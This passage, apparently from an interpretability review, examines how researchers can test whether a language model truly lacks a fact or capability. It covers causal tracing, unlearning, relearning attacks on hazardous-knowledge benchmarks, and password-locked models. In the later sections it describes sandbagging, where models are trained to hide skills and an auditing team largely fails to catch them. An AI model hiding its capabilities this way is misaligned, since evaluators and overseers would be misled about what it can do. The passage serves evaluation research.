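Which explanation is right matters less for deciding whether the model lacks the word. A search among stored words can find "unilateralism" only if the model has stored the word and enough of its meaning to match the definition. Either way, the model has what it needs to name the word, so the 21 failures were misleading as evidence that it lacked it. It remains unclear whether the word was already active inside the model when it answered "isolationism".

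First-letter hints don't work for every kind of question. Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 questions about capital cities, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. The hint recovered only 2% of the answers that the models had recognised but couldn't produce. Using the hint as a general test of stored facts would miss facts that a model might state if it were given the full article or could reason in writing.

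### What patching a failed recall can show

Qwen failed to name "unilateralism", but the same weights produced the word 20 times out of 20 once the prompt included a single letter. Even if activation patching on the original prompt identified the components that make "isolationism" the most likely answer, and found none that promote "unilateralism", it would not show that the model never stored the word.

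A model stores facts in its weights, so if the input doesn't trigger a fact, the activations may contain no trace of it. Patching a failed recall can therefore show where that attempt went wrong, but not whether the fact is encoded elsewhere in the model. This is also true when recall fails after training meant to remove the fact.

None of the three studies patched a failed recall, but their tests suggest a way to do it. The model succeeds when prompted with the article about Love and Money, so a researcher could find the components that supply "Bobby Paterson" there and check what they receive when the model fails on the plain question. If those components never receive the information about the band, the problem is in reaching the fact. If they do receive it but still don't supply the name, the model may need something else from the article, or it may store the fact in a form it can retrieve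 only with the article's wording.

Copying activations from the successful run into the failed one would be less informative, because the patch might restore the answer only by carrying the name across. When Naganna and colleagues repaired failed sums, their patches may likewise have carried the answers across.

A researcher could also probe the failed run for the missing answer. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes on the same activations. One identified the right option more often than the model did, and the other predicted which option the model would choose, often with over 90% accuracy. The activations can therefore contain information pointing to the right answer even when the model is about to give a wrong one. Finding the answer in a failed run would suggest that the model had retrieved the fact but not used it. If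 the probe found nothing, the researcher could not tell whether the model had never learned the fact or this prompt had failed to bring it out.

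## Facts located in one place and changed in another

Most of the experiments so far have changed a model's prompts or activations. Changing its weights tests localisation more directly. If one layer holds a fact, editing that layer should change the fact much more than the same edit elsewhere would. In practice, edits often work almost anywhere, and a model that has stopped giving an answer may still contain it.

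### How causal tracing locates a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, a form of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. For example, given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model predicts "Seattle". The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", then restores the clean activation at one token and one layer and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" rises. In GPT-2 XL, the peak in this measurement faded when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts differently.

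Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject's name recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, but restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" proposes that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention heads in higher layers then carry that information to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

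ROME, an editing method built to test this, treats one MLP's output weights as a lookup table. It computes a key that represents the Space Needle and a value that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes the weights so that the key retrieves the new value, while disturbing the table's other entries as little as possible. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

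### Tracing hardly predicts where edits work

ROME's success seemed to confirm that tracing had found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where researchers usually edit this model.

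For each fact and layer, they compared two scores. The tracing effect is the recovery score from activation patching, calculated from the probability of the right answer. The rewrite score measures how far an edit raises the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise:

rewrite score = (P(new answer) after the edit − P(new answer) before it) / (1 − P(new answer) before it)

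For the Space Needle, GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring some MLP outputs raised the corrupted-run probability to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. If an edit raised the probability of "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.98, the rewrite score would be about 0.98.

The researchers edited each fact at nine layers, one at a time. If edits work best where a fact is stored, the two scores should rise together. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. They then measured how much of the variance in rewrite scores each factor explained:

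| Factor | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

These figures make the case against tracing look stronger than it is. ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so there was little variation among the other layers for tracing to explain.

A second set of experiments largely avoids this problem. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer now explained an average of 58.5% of the variance, leaving much more that tracing could have explained. Yet adding the tracing effect never explained more than another 3.2%. The relationship was strongest for an edit that closely resembled tracing, in which the researchers trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise. Even then, always editing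 an early or middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with helping to reveal what MLPs do at the last token of a subject's name, and ROME does work better on average when it targets that token. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry information about a fact during a forward pass, but not which weights to change. They suggest that information builds up over many layers and that an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute.

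A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer held the original fact, and weak evidence that the fact is gone from the model. Suppose layer 17 helps GPT-J place the Autonomous University of Madrid in Spain, and an edit to layer 6 makes the model answer "Sweden". The edit leaves the weights in layer 17 unchanged.

### Where a fact is looked up and where the answer is produced

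Unlearning is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that localisation can help if it finds where the model looks up a fact. Causal tracing and attribution patching score components by their effect on the output, so they may give higher scores to components that turn a retrieved fact into an answer. Training those components could leave the fact itself intact.

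The researchers used three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and a dataset of 1,567 athletes who play basketball, baseball or football. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from each layer and chose the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. In Gemma 7B, these were layers 2 to 7.

A second dataset, CounterFact, has too many possible answers for such probes, so the researchers used path patching to find the components that write the answer directly to the logits, and then the MLPs that feed those components. For an edit of 16 facts, attribution patching selected 60% of the MLP weights that produce the answer but only 9% of those that look up the fact. Causal tracing selected 30% of the first group and 36% of the second.

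In one experiment, researchers trained models to forget which athletes play basketball, updating only selected weights. They then asked the models about the athletes, using both the original wording and multiple-choice questions.

| Weights trained | Still right, original wording | Still right, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact lookup | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% |
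| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

When attribution patching was used to choose which weights to train, the model appeared to have forgotten everything on the original questions, but it still answered most of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Training the lookup MLPs produced much more robust forgetting. Training the whole model was almost as effective, so choosing weights by their effect on the output was worse than not localising at all.

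The lookup-trained model was right 11% of the time, but guessing among four sports would be right 25% of the time. The model had probably learned to avoid answering "basketball", so its low score doesn't show that it had lost the information.

Guo and colleagues tested whether forgotten facts return. They trained models to give the wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes, then retrained them on the true sports of half these athletes and tested them on the other half. Retraining recovered up to 63% of the forgotten facts after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Here too, training the whole model or randomly chosen components was competitive with training the lookup MLPs.

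Relearning tests need facts that don't predict one another. When the researchers changed every basketball player's sport to golf, retraining the model on half the players fully restored the facts about the other half under every method, because the model could learn one rule for all of them. On CounterFact, the model regained no more than 7% under any method. The researchers took this as a sign that the test was too weak, not that the facts were gone.

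Probes gave more direct evidence of what remained after editing. The researchers trained them on athletes whose sports they hadn't changed, then tested them on athletes whose sports they had changed. After edits guided by causal tracing, the probes could still read the original sport from the early layers with nearly 100% accuracy, even though the models now gave a different answer. The probes found the original sport least often after edits to the lookup MLPs. That comparison is partly circular, since the researchers had used probes to choose which layers to edit, but the multiple-choice results don't have this problem.

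### Does removed knowledge come back?

More recent tests have mostly found that knowledge targeted by unlearning returns with further training. Many use WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model regained nearly all of its performance on the biology questions after 200 training steps. None of the three unlearning methods tested was robust.

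*Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) gives a similar result for Qwen3-8B, which originally scored 64.8% on those questions. Unlearning cut this to 38.9%, but 25 steps of training on 100 examples brought it back to 61.0%. The paper's own method, which restricts unlearning to selected parts of the model, slowed the recovery but did not prevent it. After 100 steps, the model scored 58.4% with this method and 64.5% with the standard one.

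These recoveries could in principle reflect new learning, although 100 examples can't have taught the model much biology. Three findings make that explanation less plausible:

- **Different facts.** *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes models that recovered forgotten answers after training on sentences of the same form about other people or things. Training on the same subjects in a different format didn't have this effect.
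- **A different field.** *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) reports that attacks aimed at biology could also restore knowledge of cybersecurity, which biology questions could hardly have taught.
- **Fewer weights.** The same paper lists pruning among the attacks that can restore forgotten knowledge. Pruning only removes weights, so it can't add facts.

*Beyond Forgetting* also reports that training on unrelated examples did not restore the knowledge. A researcher who tried only unrelated examples would have wrongly concluded that the knowledge was gone.

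A model can also fail to relearn because unlearning has damaged it more generally. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) describes relearning tests on 11 unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The version made with RMU, a common method that disrupts the activations of one layer, regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but only because their general behaviour had collapsed.

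The most informative comparison is with a model that never learned the facts. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) makes this comparison by training models on the forgotten facts. Models unlearned with three common methods relearned them quickly. The paper's own method slowed relearning, but still did worse than retraining a model without the facts.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) reports a better result. Each model unlearned 10% of a dataset and was then retrained on a tenth of that data. The test measured how easily the model could complete a forgotten answer from its first few words. With one method, the unlearned model stayed close throughout the retraining to a model that had never seen the data. This is the best evidence here that training can bring a model close to "not contained", although it covers only one measure and a small amount of retraining.

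### Backup heads and self-repair

Ablation can mislead in the opposite way, by making an important component look unimportant. The standard example is GPT-2 small's circuit for the name task, in which three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name into the answer. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, the logit difference between the right and wrong names fell by only 5%, though they had expected the circuit to fail.

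Wang and colleagues then repeated their path patching on the damaged model and found eight heads that had taken over. In the intact model, four of these backup heads resembled name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured a name that was the subject of a clause. They suggested that the redundancy might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name task made the model better at compensating for the loss of one name mover.

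Backup heads are one reason why a faithful circuit can be incomplete. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same set of heads, K, from the circuit C and from the full model M:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Here F is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, removing the same heads from both should affect F equally. Their circuit passed this test when they removed random sets of heads or all the heads of one type. But when they searched for the sets that made F differ most between the circuit and the model, the gap reached 3.09, 87% of the full model's original logit difference.

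Such backups are hard to find by ablating one component at a time. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured this on the same circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backup heads as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the heads' individual effects would suggest.

Their method scores each head by how much more it matters once the name movers have gone:

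backup score = (effect of ablating the head without the name movers) − (effect of ablating it with them present)

To compare methods, Gong and colleagues calculated how often each method ranked a known backup head above another head, where chance is 0.5. Ablating one head at a time in the intact model scored 0.60, and the best of the other methods that examine only the intact model scored 0.67. The backup score reached 0.94. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every test that examines only the intact model.

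The method starts by removing a known set of components, so it can find backups for a mechanism that researchers have already located, but it can't rule out a separate mechanism that nobody has found. In eight other models, it produced more complete circuits than random additions did.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups are dormant. They argue that these components already push against the main ones in the intact model, and that ablation merely releases the pressure. To test this, they varied a component's signal gradually instead of removing it. A strength of 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal from a prompt with the opposite answer. Over this range, they model another component's contribution to the right answer as a straight line:

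contribution = own contribution + coupling × signal strength

Suppose the component's own contribution is 0.2 and the coupling is −0.5. In the intact model, the component contributes −0.3, so it works against the right answer. If a researcher removes the main signal, the component contributes 0.2 and appears to compensate for the loss, although it follows the same rule in both cases.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions in four models that judged statements true or false. Of these, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of the 68 opposed it. On the name task in GPT-2 small, the rule held for seven of the ten heads they could test, and all seven opposed the name movers.

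Whichever account is right, GPT-2 small can still do the name task without its name movers, so other components must have access to the answer. A small effect from ablating a component therefore doesn't show that the component is unimportant. Even a component whose ablation alone has no effect may preserve the capability when others are ablated.

### Removing a capability by ablating five heads

Some components have no adequate backup. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) greatly reduced whole capabilities by setting the outputs of just five attention heads to zero. They studied six Llama and Qwen models, each with 1 to 14 billion parameters and 512 to 1,920 heads.

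Testing every head one at a time would take a long time, so the researchers ablated random groups of heads and recorded the model's score each time. They then used a regression to estimate each head's effect, assuming that only a few heads matter and that their effects roughly add up. This took as few as 100 tests for a model with 1,024 heads. Because of that assumption, the method could miss a capability that either of two heads can support alone.

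The table shows the range of results across the six models. The general benchmarks cover common sense, reading, science and broad academic knowledge.

| Capability | Average fall on its own test | Average fall on general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 23 to 61 points | 0.2 to 1.3 points |
| Writing code | 7 to 49 points | 0.7 to 3.7 points |
| Swearing | 22 to 80 points | 0.1 to 1.5 points |
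| Rhyming | 17 to 33 points | 0.5 to 3.6 points |

In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating five random heads lowered the mathematics test score by only about 6 points, compared with 41 for the selected heads. Ablating the selected heads also cut accuracy on a separate arithmetic test by 60 points, so their effect wasn't specific to one set of questions. Bair and colleagues excluded "universal" heads, whose ablation damages almost every task. These heads resemble the shared components that made many task circuits unspecific.

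These results show that the models normally depend on the selected heads, but not that the heads contain the capability. Bair and colleagues say that the heads are necessary but not sufficient, because a model performed poorly when they kept those heads and removed most of the others. Earlier research found that two of the mathematics heads in Llama 3.1 8B attend to the first and second numbers in a calculation. Without these heads, later layers may still be able to add but never receive the numbers. The neurons that Feucht and colleagues found doing addition in this model are in layer 18, after both heads.

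Bair and colleagues report no attempt to recover the lost capabilities through prompting or retraining. The ablated models therefore lack them only in the sense of "not shown", and often only in part. Llama 3.1 8B originally solved 78.5% of the mathematics problems and still solved over a third on average after losing the five heads. Unlearned knowledge tends to return quickly, so brief training might restore much of the lost performance. The swearing test is especially hard to interpret because it counts the swear words in a model's replies, so a model that had become more reluctant to swear would score the same as one that no longer knew the words.

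Bair and colleagues' results on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, show how a change in format can look like a loss of knowledge. In the two smallest Llama models, ablating a single head reduced accuracy on WMDP to about chance. It also reduced accuracy to about chance on MMLU, a test of general academic knowledge with similar multiple-choice questions, but left accuracy largely unchanged on the other general benchmarks. The researchers suggest that the head handles this kind of question, not hazardous knowledge in particular. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found no small set of heads whose removal greatly reduced accuracy on WMDP.

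Removing heads can also improve a model. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for up to three heads whose ablation would raise accuracy on a task. They chose the heads using one set of questions and tested the ablations on another, with no further training. Accuracy rose in all 12 combinations of model and task, by between 1.3 and 13.1 percentage points, though the smallest gains could be noise.

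SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, gained the most, with its arithmetic accuracy rising from 70.4% to 83.5%. The test had 1,000 problems, so the ablated model solved at least 131 that the intact model got wrong. The ablation added no weights and supplied no answers, so the intact model already had the components to solve those problems, and other heads were interfering with them.

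## How to test a claim that a capability is absent

A model can fail at problems that it has the components to solve, as SmolLM3 did with arithmetic. Researchers therefore need several kinds of test to show that a capability is absent, because each kind can miss abilities that another would find.

The invented claim "Model M cannot identify the older of two people" can show how seven such tests can be used together. M is an imaginary model with 8 billion parameters, and its results are also imaginary. Its developer asked it 1,000 questions such as "Who is older, Novak or Ruiz?" and it got 510 right. The older person came first in half the questions, so guessing would get about 500 right.

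### Step 1: State the claim and the budget

So far, the developer knows only that the ability is "not shown". To claim that it is "not reachable", they have to say in advance how hard they will try and what result would prove them wrong. For example, they might allow 20 wordings, up to 16 worked examples and 500 words of written reasoning, and agree to drop the claim if M gets more than 60% right under any of these conditions. Without such a rule, a tester can stop early if they expect M to fail, or keep trying prompts until one happens to score well if they expect it to succeed.

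The budget should also specify what a prompt may contain. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) says that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out, where "reasonable" means that the prompt doesn't supply the capability. Telling a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. By the same rule, the developer may tell M to recall the two birth years but may not list them.

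A model can also use cues in the questions to answer correctly without the capability being tested. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, where random guessing scores 25%. In the age test, a model might guess that a retired judge is older than a pop singer without knowing either birth year. The developer should therefore pair people with similar careers and report results separately for small and large age gaps.

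### Step 2: Vary the prompt and put a limit on the failures

Suppose M scores between 48% and 54% on all 20 wordings. If each wording has a probability p of working, the chance that all 20 fail is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.14. So 0 successes in 20 independent attempts still allow a success rate of up to about 14% at 95% confidence, as Xia and colleagues note for repeated samples. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 failures in a row, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

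This limit applies only to the population the attempts came from. Twenty samples from one prompt don't show how the model would do on other prompts, and twenty light edits of one sentence are hardly independent. The sampling settings matter too. When Xia and colleagues made two of their models sample more conservatively, the number of words those models failed to name went up.

The formula also needs a task on which lucky guesses are rare. On a single two-way question, M will be right half the time by luck, so the developer has to ask how many answers it could know. If M knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, then

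accuracy = k + (1 − k) / 2

M's 510 correct answers give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 48% to 54%, so M could be answering up to about 8% of the questions correctly without guessing. A score far below 50% would also count against the claim that the capability is absent, because a model that reliably picks the younger person can tell the two apart.

The developer then has M write each person's birth year before it answers, and its score rises to 740 out of 1,000, which refutes the original claim. If M had failed here too, the developer could have concluded that most ordinary ways of asking within the budget would not reveal the ability, though a rare prompt or training still might.

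The steps so far have not ruled out a narrower claim, that M cannot identify who is older in the first word of its answer. The remaining steps test whether M lacks this ability in the strongest sense, "not contained".

### Step 3: Check that the model knows each birth year

M can't compare two birth years that it doesn't know. The developer asks for each year separately and sorts the 1,000 pairs by the result:

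| Pairs | Number | Right in the first word | Right after writing the years |
|---|---|---|---|
| M states both years correctly | 480 | 250 (52%) | 466 (97%) |
| M gets at least one year wrong | 520 | 260 (50%) | 274 (53%) |

Only the 480 pairs in the first row are a fair test of comparison, because M's poor first-word score on them can't be due to missing birth years. The other 520 should be set aside rather than counted as evidence that M lacks those years, since a hint or a passage from the right article can get a model to state a fact that a plain question doesn't.

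Next, the developer puts the years in the question: "Novak was born in 1932 and Ruiz in 1945. Who is older?" M now answers 95% of these questions correctly in its first word, so it can compare years that it reads. It has the facts and can compare numbers, but seems unable to connect the two without writing.

Both checks are necessary, because a model can succeed with the facts in the prompt whether or not it has stored them. O'Brien and colleagues removed certain biology from their models' training data, and the models could still answer questions about it when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

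### Step 4: Measure the engagement of a known circuit

M succeeds on the questions that state both years, so the developer can use them to locate a comparison circuit. The developer then measures how strongly M uses that circuit on the 480 questions without years. Suppose the circuit's average engagement is 0.50 with the years and 0.05 without them.

To get a baseline for these numbers, the developer repeats the measurement on equally many random neurons from the same layers and gets about 0.01 both times. Joshi and colleagues warn that, without a precise target, even well-designed metrics can give high scores to structure that is hardly different from random. For example, automatically written descriptions of a model's features can score well even when the features are random.

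The developer also has to show that engagement is higher on questions M answers correctly than on those it misses. De Varda and colleagues could make this comparison for arithmetic because their models solved some problems in a given format and missed others. M is close to chance on the 480 questions, so most of its right answers are probably guesses. A set that M can partly solve would work better, such as questions with the years written out in words. If engagement is no higher on the questions M solves in that set, the 0.05 may reflect only a change of wording.

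If engagement passes these checks, the low score means this circuit probably did not produce M's first-word answers. M might still have another circuit that can do the comparison, or this circuit might work if it received the years.

Joshi and colleagues explain this gap by distinguishing three kinds of claim: that two things occur together, that changing one changes the other, and that a particular output would have been different under a change nobody made. Evidence for one kind doesn't establish the next. The claim that M cannot do something is partly about changes nobody has made, so measuring the circuit on existing prompts can't prove it.

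### Step 5: Transfer activations from successful prompts

The developer can test whether the circuit would work if it received the years. When M processes "Novak was born in the year", its late layers should carry 1932, the year it is about to output, even though the prompt doesn't contain it. The developer copies that late-layer activation into an earlier layer at Novak's name while M processes the age question, and does the same for Ruiz. This resembles back-patching, except that the activation comes from a different prompt.

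If M then answered correctly, two controls would help to explain why:

- **A different person's year.** The developer copies the activation for Marsh, born in 1950, to Novak's name. If M is comparing years, it should now say that Ruiz is older, because 1945 is before 1950. Marsh's prompt never mentions Ruiz, so the patch can't simply have carried the answer across.
- **A random vector of the same length.** As with the patch that helped Qwen to check sums, this would show whether disruption alone is enough.

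The developer should also try the patch on a comparable model that never learned the skill. O'Brien and colleagues used 32 questions to optimise changes to activations. The changes raised multiple-choice scores surprisingly well, even in models trained on filtered data, but they did not work when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers suspect that the changes produced general tricks for multiple-choice questions. An age question offers two choices, so it has the same weakness.

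Suppose M scores 54% with the real activations and 53% with random ones. Then M's problem is probably not just that the recalled years arrive at the wrong place, at least for the layers and positions tested. A failed patch is much weaker evidence than a successful one, though, because a different layer might work, or M might represent a year it recalls differently from one it reads.

### Step 6: Train briefly and compare

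The developer now trains M to answer age questions in one word, then tests it on other people whose birth years it has learned. The developer does the same with a comparison model that has the same design and training data, minus the passages comparing people's ages. The comparison model still learned the birth years.

| Training questions | M | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 50% |
| 50 | 55% | 54% |
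| 500 | 71% | 70% |
| 5,000 | 93% | 92% |

The two models improve together, which is good evidence that M had no hidden ability that a little practice would have brought out. The training probably taught M the skill. If M had reached 90% after 50 questions while the comparison model stayed at 54%, M would probably have had most of the skill already. The developer needs the whole curve because the scores after 5,000 questions could be similar in either case.

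Training a second model from scratch takes a lot of compute. A weaker control that takes less is to teach M an arbitrary ranking of birth years as well. If M learns the true order no faster than the arbitrary one, its learning speed is no evidence that it already had the skill.

### How quickly hidden capabilities come back

Fifty questions would be a poor test if hidden abilities usually took thousands to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues measured how many it takes using password-locked models, which perform well when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a much weaker model. Good performance with the password shows that the ability is there, so the researchers can try to recover it without the password.

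They locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four tasks: writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining errors in code, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations. The researchers suggest that a short answer gives the model less information and is easier to memorise. Age questions also have short answers, so M's score after 500 questions is much better evidence than its score after one or even 50.

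The method of training also matters. Training on demonstrations from a weaker model, Llama 7B, brought the locked models above Llama's level but often left them far below what they could do with the password. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own correct attempts, worked only when the locked model sometimes succeeded. It did badly on mathematics because the locked model was imitating a model that rarely found the right answer.

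Most of these models learned their skills first and learned to hide them later, which could make the skills unusually easy to recover. To check, the researchers trained transformers with 18 million parameters to apply sequences of simple functions. Models locked throughout training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked afterwards, but the amount was still small.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test more realistic. One team prepared five models, some of them password-locked, and another team, without the passwords, had to find which were sandbagging, or concealing what they could do. Training on one correct demonstration of the evaluation task fully restored performance in all the sandbagging models. Training on other tasks, or training the models not to refuse, did not work.

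However, the demonstration sometimes improved the honest models too, perhaps because it clarified the task. A jump in accuracy after training therefore does not prove that a model was hiding something, which is another reason to train a comparison model.

### Models that never read the material

One way to build such a comparison model is to filter its training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these models, they removed biology documents that could help someone make a weapon from the training data. Their strong filter removed about 8% of documents from the main stage of training and 9% from a shorter final stage.

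They then trained the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, whereas earlier methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model had consistently failed within several hundred steps.

Training on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't improve the filtered models' answers about dangerous biology, but it quickly undid the suppression in models that had learned the material. Wikipedia text is unlikely to have taught them such specialised material so quickly, so the recovery suggests that they still had it. A lack of recovery would be weaker evidence that the knowledge was absent, because unlearned knowledge sometimes returns only after training on related examples.

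Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered medical content from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their most effective method replaced individual medical tokens with a placeholder instead of discarding whole documents. The largest model trained with this method predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with less than a seven-thousandth of the compute. With whole documents removed, the model matched an ordinary one trained with about a thirtieth of the compute. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams.

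They also applied RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a layer's activations, to a model that had learned medicine normally. It started with a much higher prediction error on medical text than the filtered models. Yet it needed only one-thirteenth as many training tokens as the token-filtered model to match an ordinary model, so the higher starting error did not show which model lacked the knowledge.

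A probe could also suggest that a model has a capability it lacks. Rathi and Radford found that a linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens almost as well in filtered models as in ordinary ones, but it did less well at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model can therefore contain a detectable signal for whether a token is medical while knowing very little medicine.

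Fast learning does not prove that a model already had the knowledge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most strongly medical documents, which made up 20% of the tokens, from the training data of a model with about 1 billion parameters. The model trained on about 20 billion tokens in total. After training on only 100,000 more tokens, from medical papers, it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered data. Without a comparison model, a researcher could easily mistake this for the return of hidden knowledge.

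This doesn't contradict the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues found, because the two studies measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers partly by learning their style and vocabulary, but it needs particular facts to answer questions about biology. So the developer should judge M by its answers about new people, not by how well it predicts text about ages.

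Slow learning is ambiguous too. Glarou and Jaggi trained another model on the same filtered data, but every 50 steps they also made it worse at predicting some of the medical documents they had removed. It then needed 2.09 million tokens to catch up, about 20 times as many as the model trained on filtered data alone. Training can therefore create an obstacle that makes a model learn more slowly than one that never saw the material. If M learned much more slowly than its comparison model, the developer should suspect such an obstacle before claiming that M lacks the ability.

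### Step 7: Run a positive control

The methods behind all of M's negative results might be too weak to find the ability. The developer can check this with a similar model, N, that compares ages correctly in its first word. One researcher locks this ability with a password, and another runs steps 2 to 6 on N without knowing the password. If the second researcher also concludes that N can't compare ages, the procedure is too weak to support the claim about M.

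Several plausible tests can all fail this kind of check. In the auditing game, the team looking for sandbaggers first had 160 person-hours to study transcripts, try prompts and use probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

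Finding one hidden ability does not show that a procedure is reliable. Even a procedure that finds five out of five hidden abilities could still miss up to about 45% of similar ones, by the same calculation as in step 2. Taylor and colleagues say that their ten models, including five from a practice game, were too few for any statistical guarantee.

Individual tests need controls too. Xia and colleagues checked their four-option recognition test on words that each model could name, and the models recognised 87% to 99% of them. The test's format was therefore unlikely to be the reason a model failed to recognise other words. Similarly, the developer should try the patch from step 5 on a task where M is known to combine a recalled fact with another operation.

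The control should also be about as hard to detect as the ability in question. Greenblatt et al. and Taylor et al. warn that password-locked skills may be easier to recover than naturally hidden ones. If the procedure finds N's ability and several harder examples but nothing in M, the developer can reasonably say that M probably doesn't contain a ready-made ability to compare recalled birth years in one word. That claim covers only people like those in the test and abilities as accessible as those in the controls.

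### When two internal states give the same reading

A probe that reads only the decade of someone's birth gives the same result for 1932 and 1938, even if the model distinguishes the two years and uses the difference. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves more generally that a probe that gives the same reading for two internal states cannot show that the model treats them alike.

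Joshi and colleagues use the analogy of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at or weighing them reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Better instruments help with neural networks too, but a researcher who finds no difference still has to show that the instrument could have detected the relevant one.

### Complete accounts of small models

Researchers could avoid searching for a hidden ability if they could explain everything a model does. In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) set out what such an explanation must achieve. They describe a network as a readable program, with one step for each part of the network, and translate between the network's activations and the program's symbols.

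One of their examples is a small transformer that reads logical formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables. It has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. They say the first block identifies the clauses and the second evaluates the formula under different assignments, of which there are only 32 when the formula has five variables.

The account has to meet four conditions, each on all but a small share ε of inputs:

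1. After any number of steps, the program has the same symbols as a researcher would read from the network at that point.
2. Each step is also correct individually when it starts from symbols read from the network.
3. Replacing everything in the network up to a given point with the program leaves the network's answer unchanged.
4. Replacing any single part of the network with the matching step also leaves the answer unchanged.

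The first condition, for example, is

Pr(symbols read from the network after part i = the program's symbols after step i) ≥ 1 − ε

Researchers can estimate ε by testing random inputs and counting violations. If they find none in 3,000 inputs, ε is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence.

Checking each step individually isn't enough because small errors can add up. If each of 100 steps is wrong on 1% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on every input. The first and third conditions therefore test several steps together.

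An account that met all four conditions could support a claim that a capability is absent. For example, if the program never counts how many assignments satisfy the formula, the network's answers on the tested kind of input almost never depend on that count. The network might still compute the count without using it, because translating activations into symbols can discard information.

Rare inputs are a bigger problem. Suppose a researcher tests a small password-locked model only on prompts without the password. An account of its weak behaviour could meet all four conditions and still omit the hidden skill. To rule out such a skill, the account has to hold for every input the model can receive. A researcher can test every input to a tiny model that only adds two numbers modulo 100, because there are only 10,000. When there are too many inputs to test, the researcher needs a proof from the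 weights that covers the untested ones.

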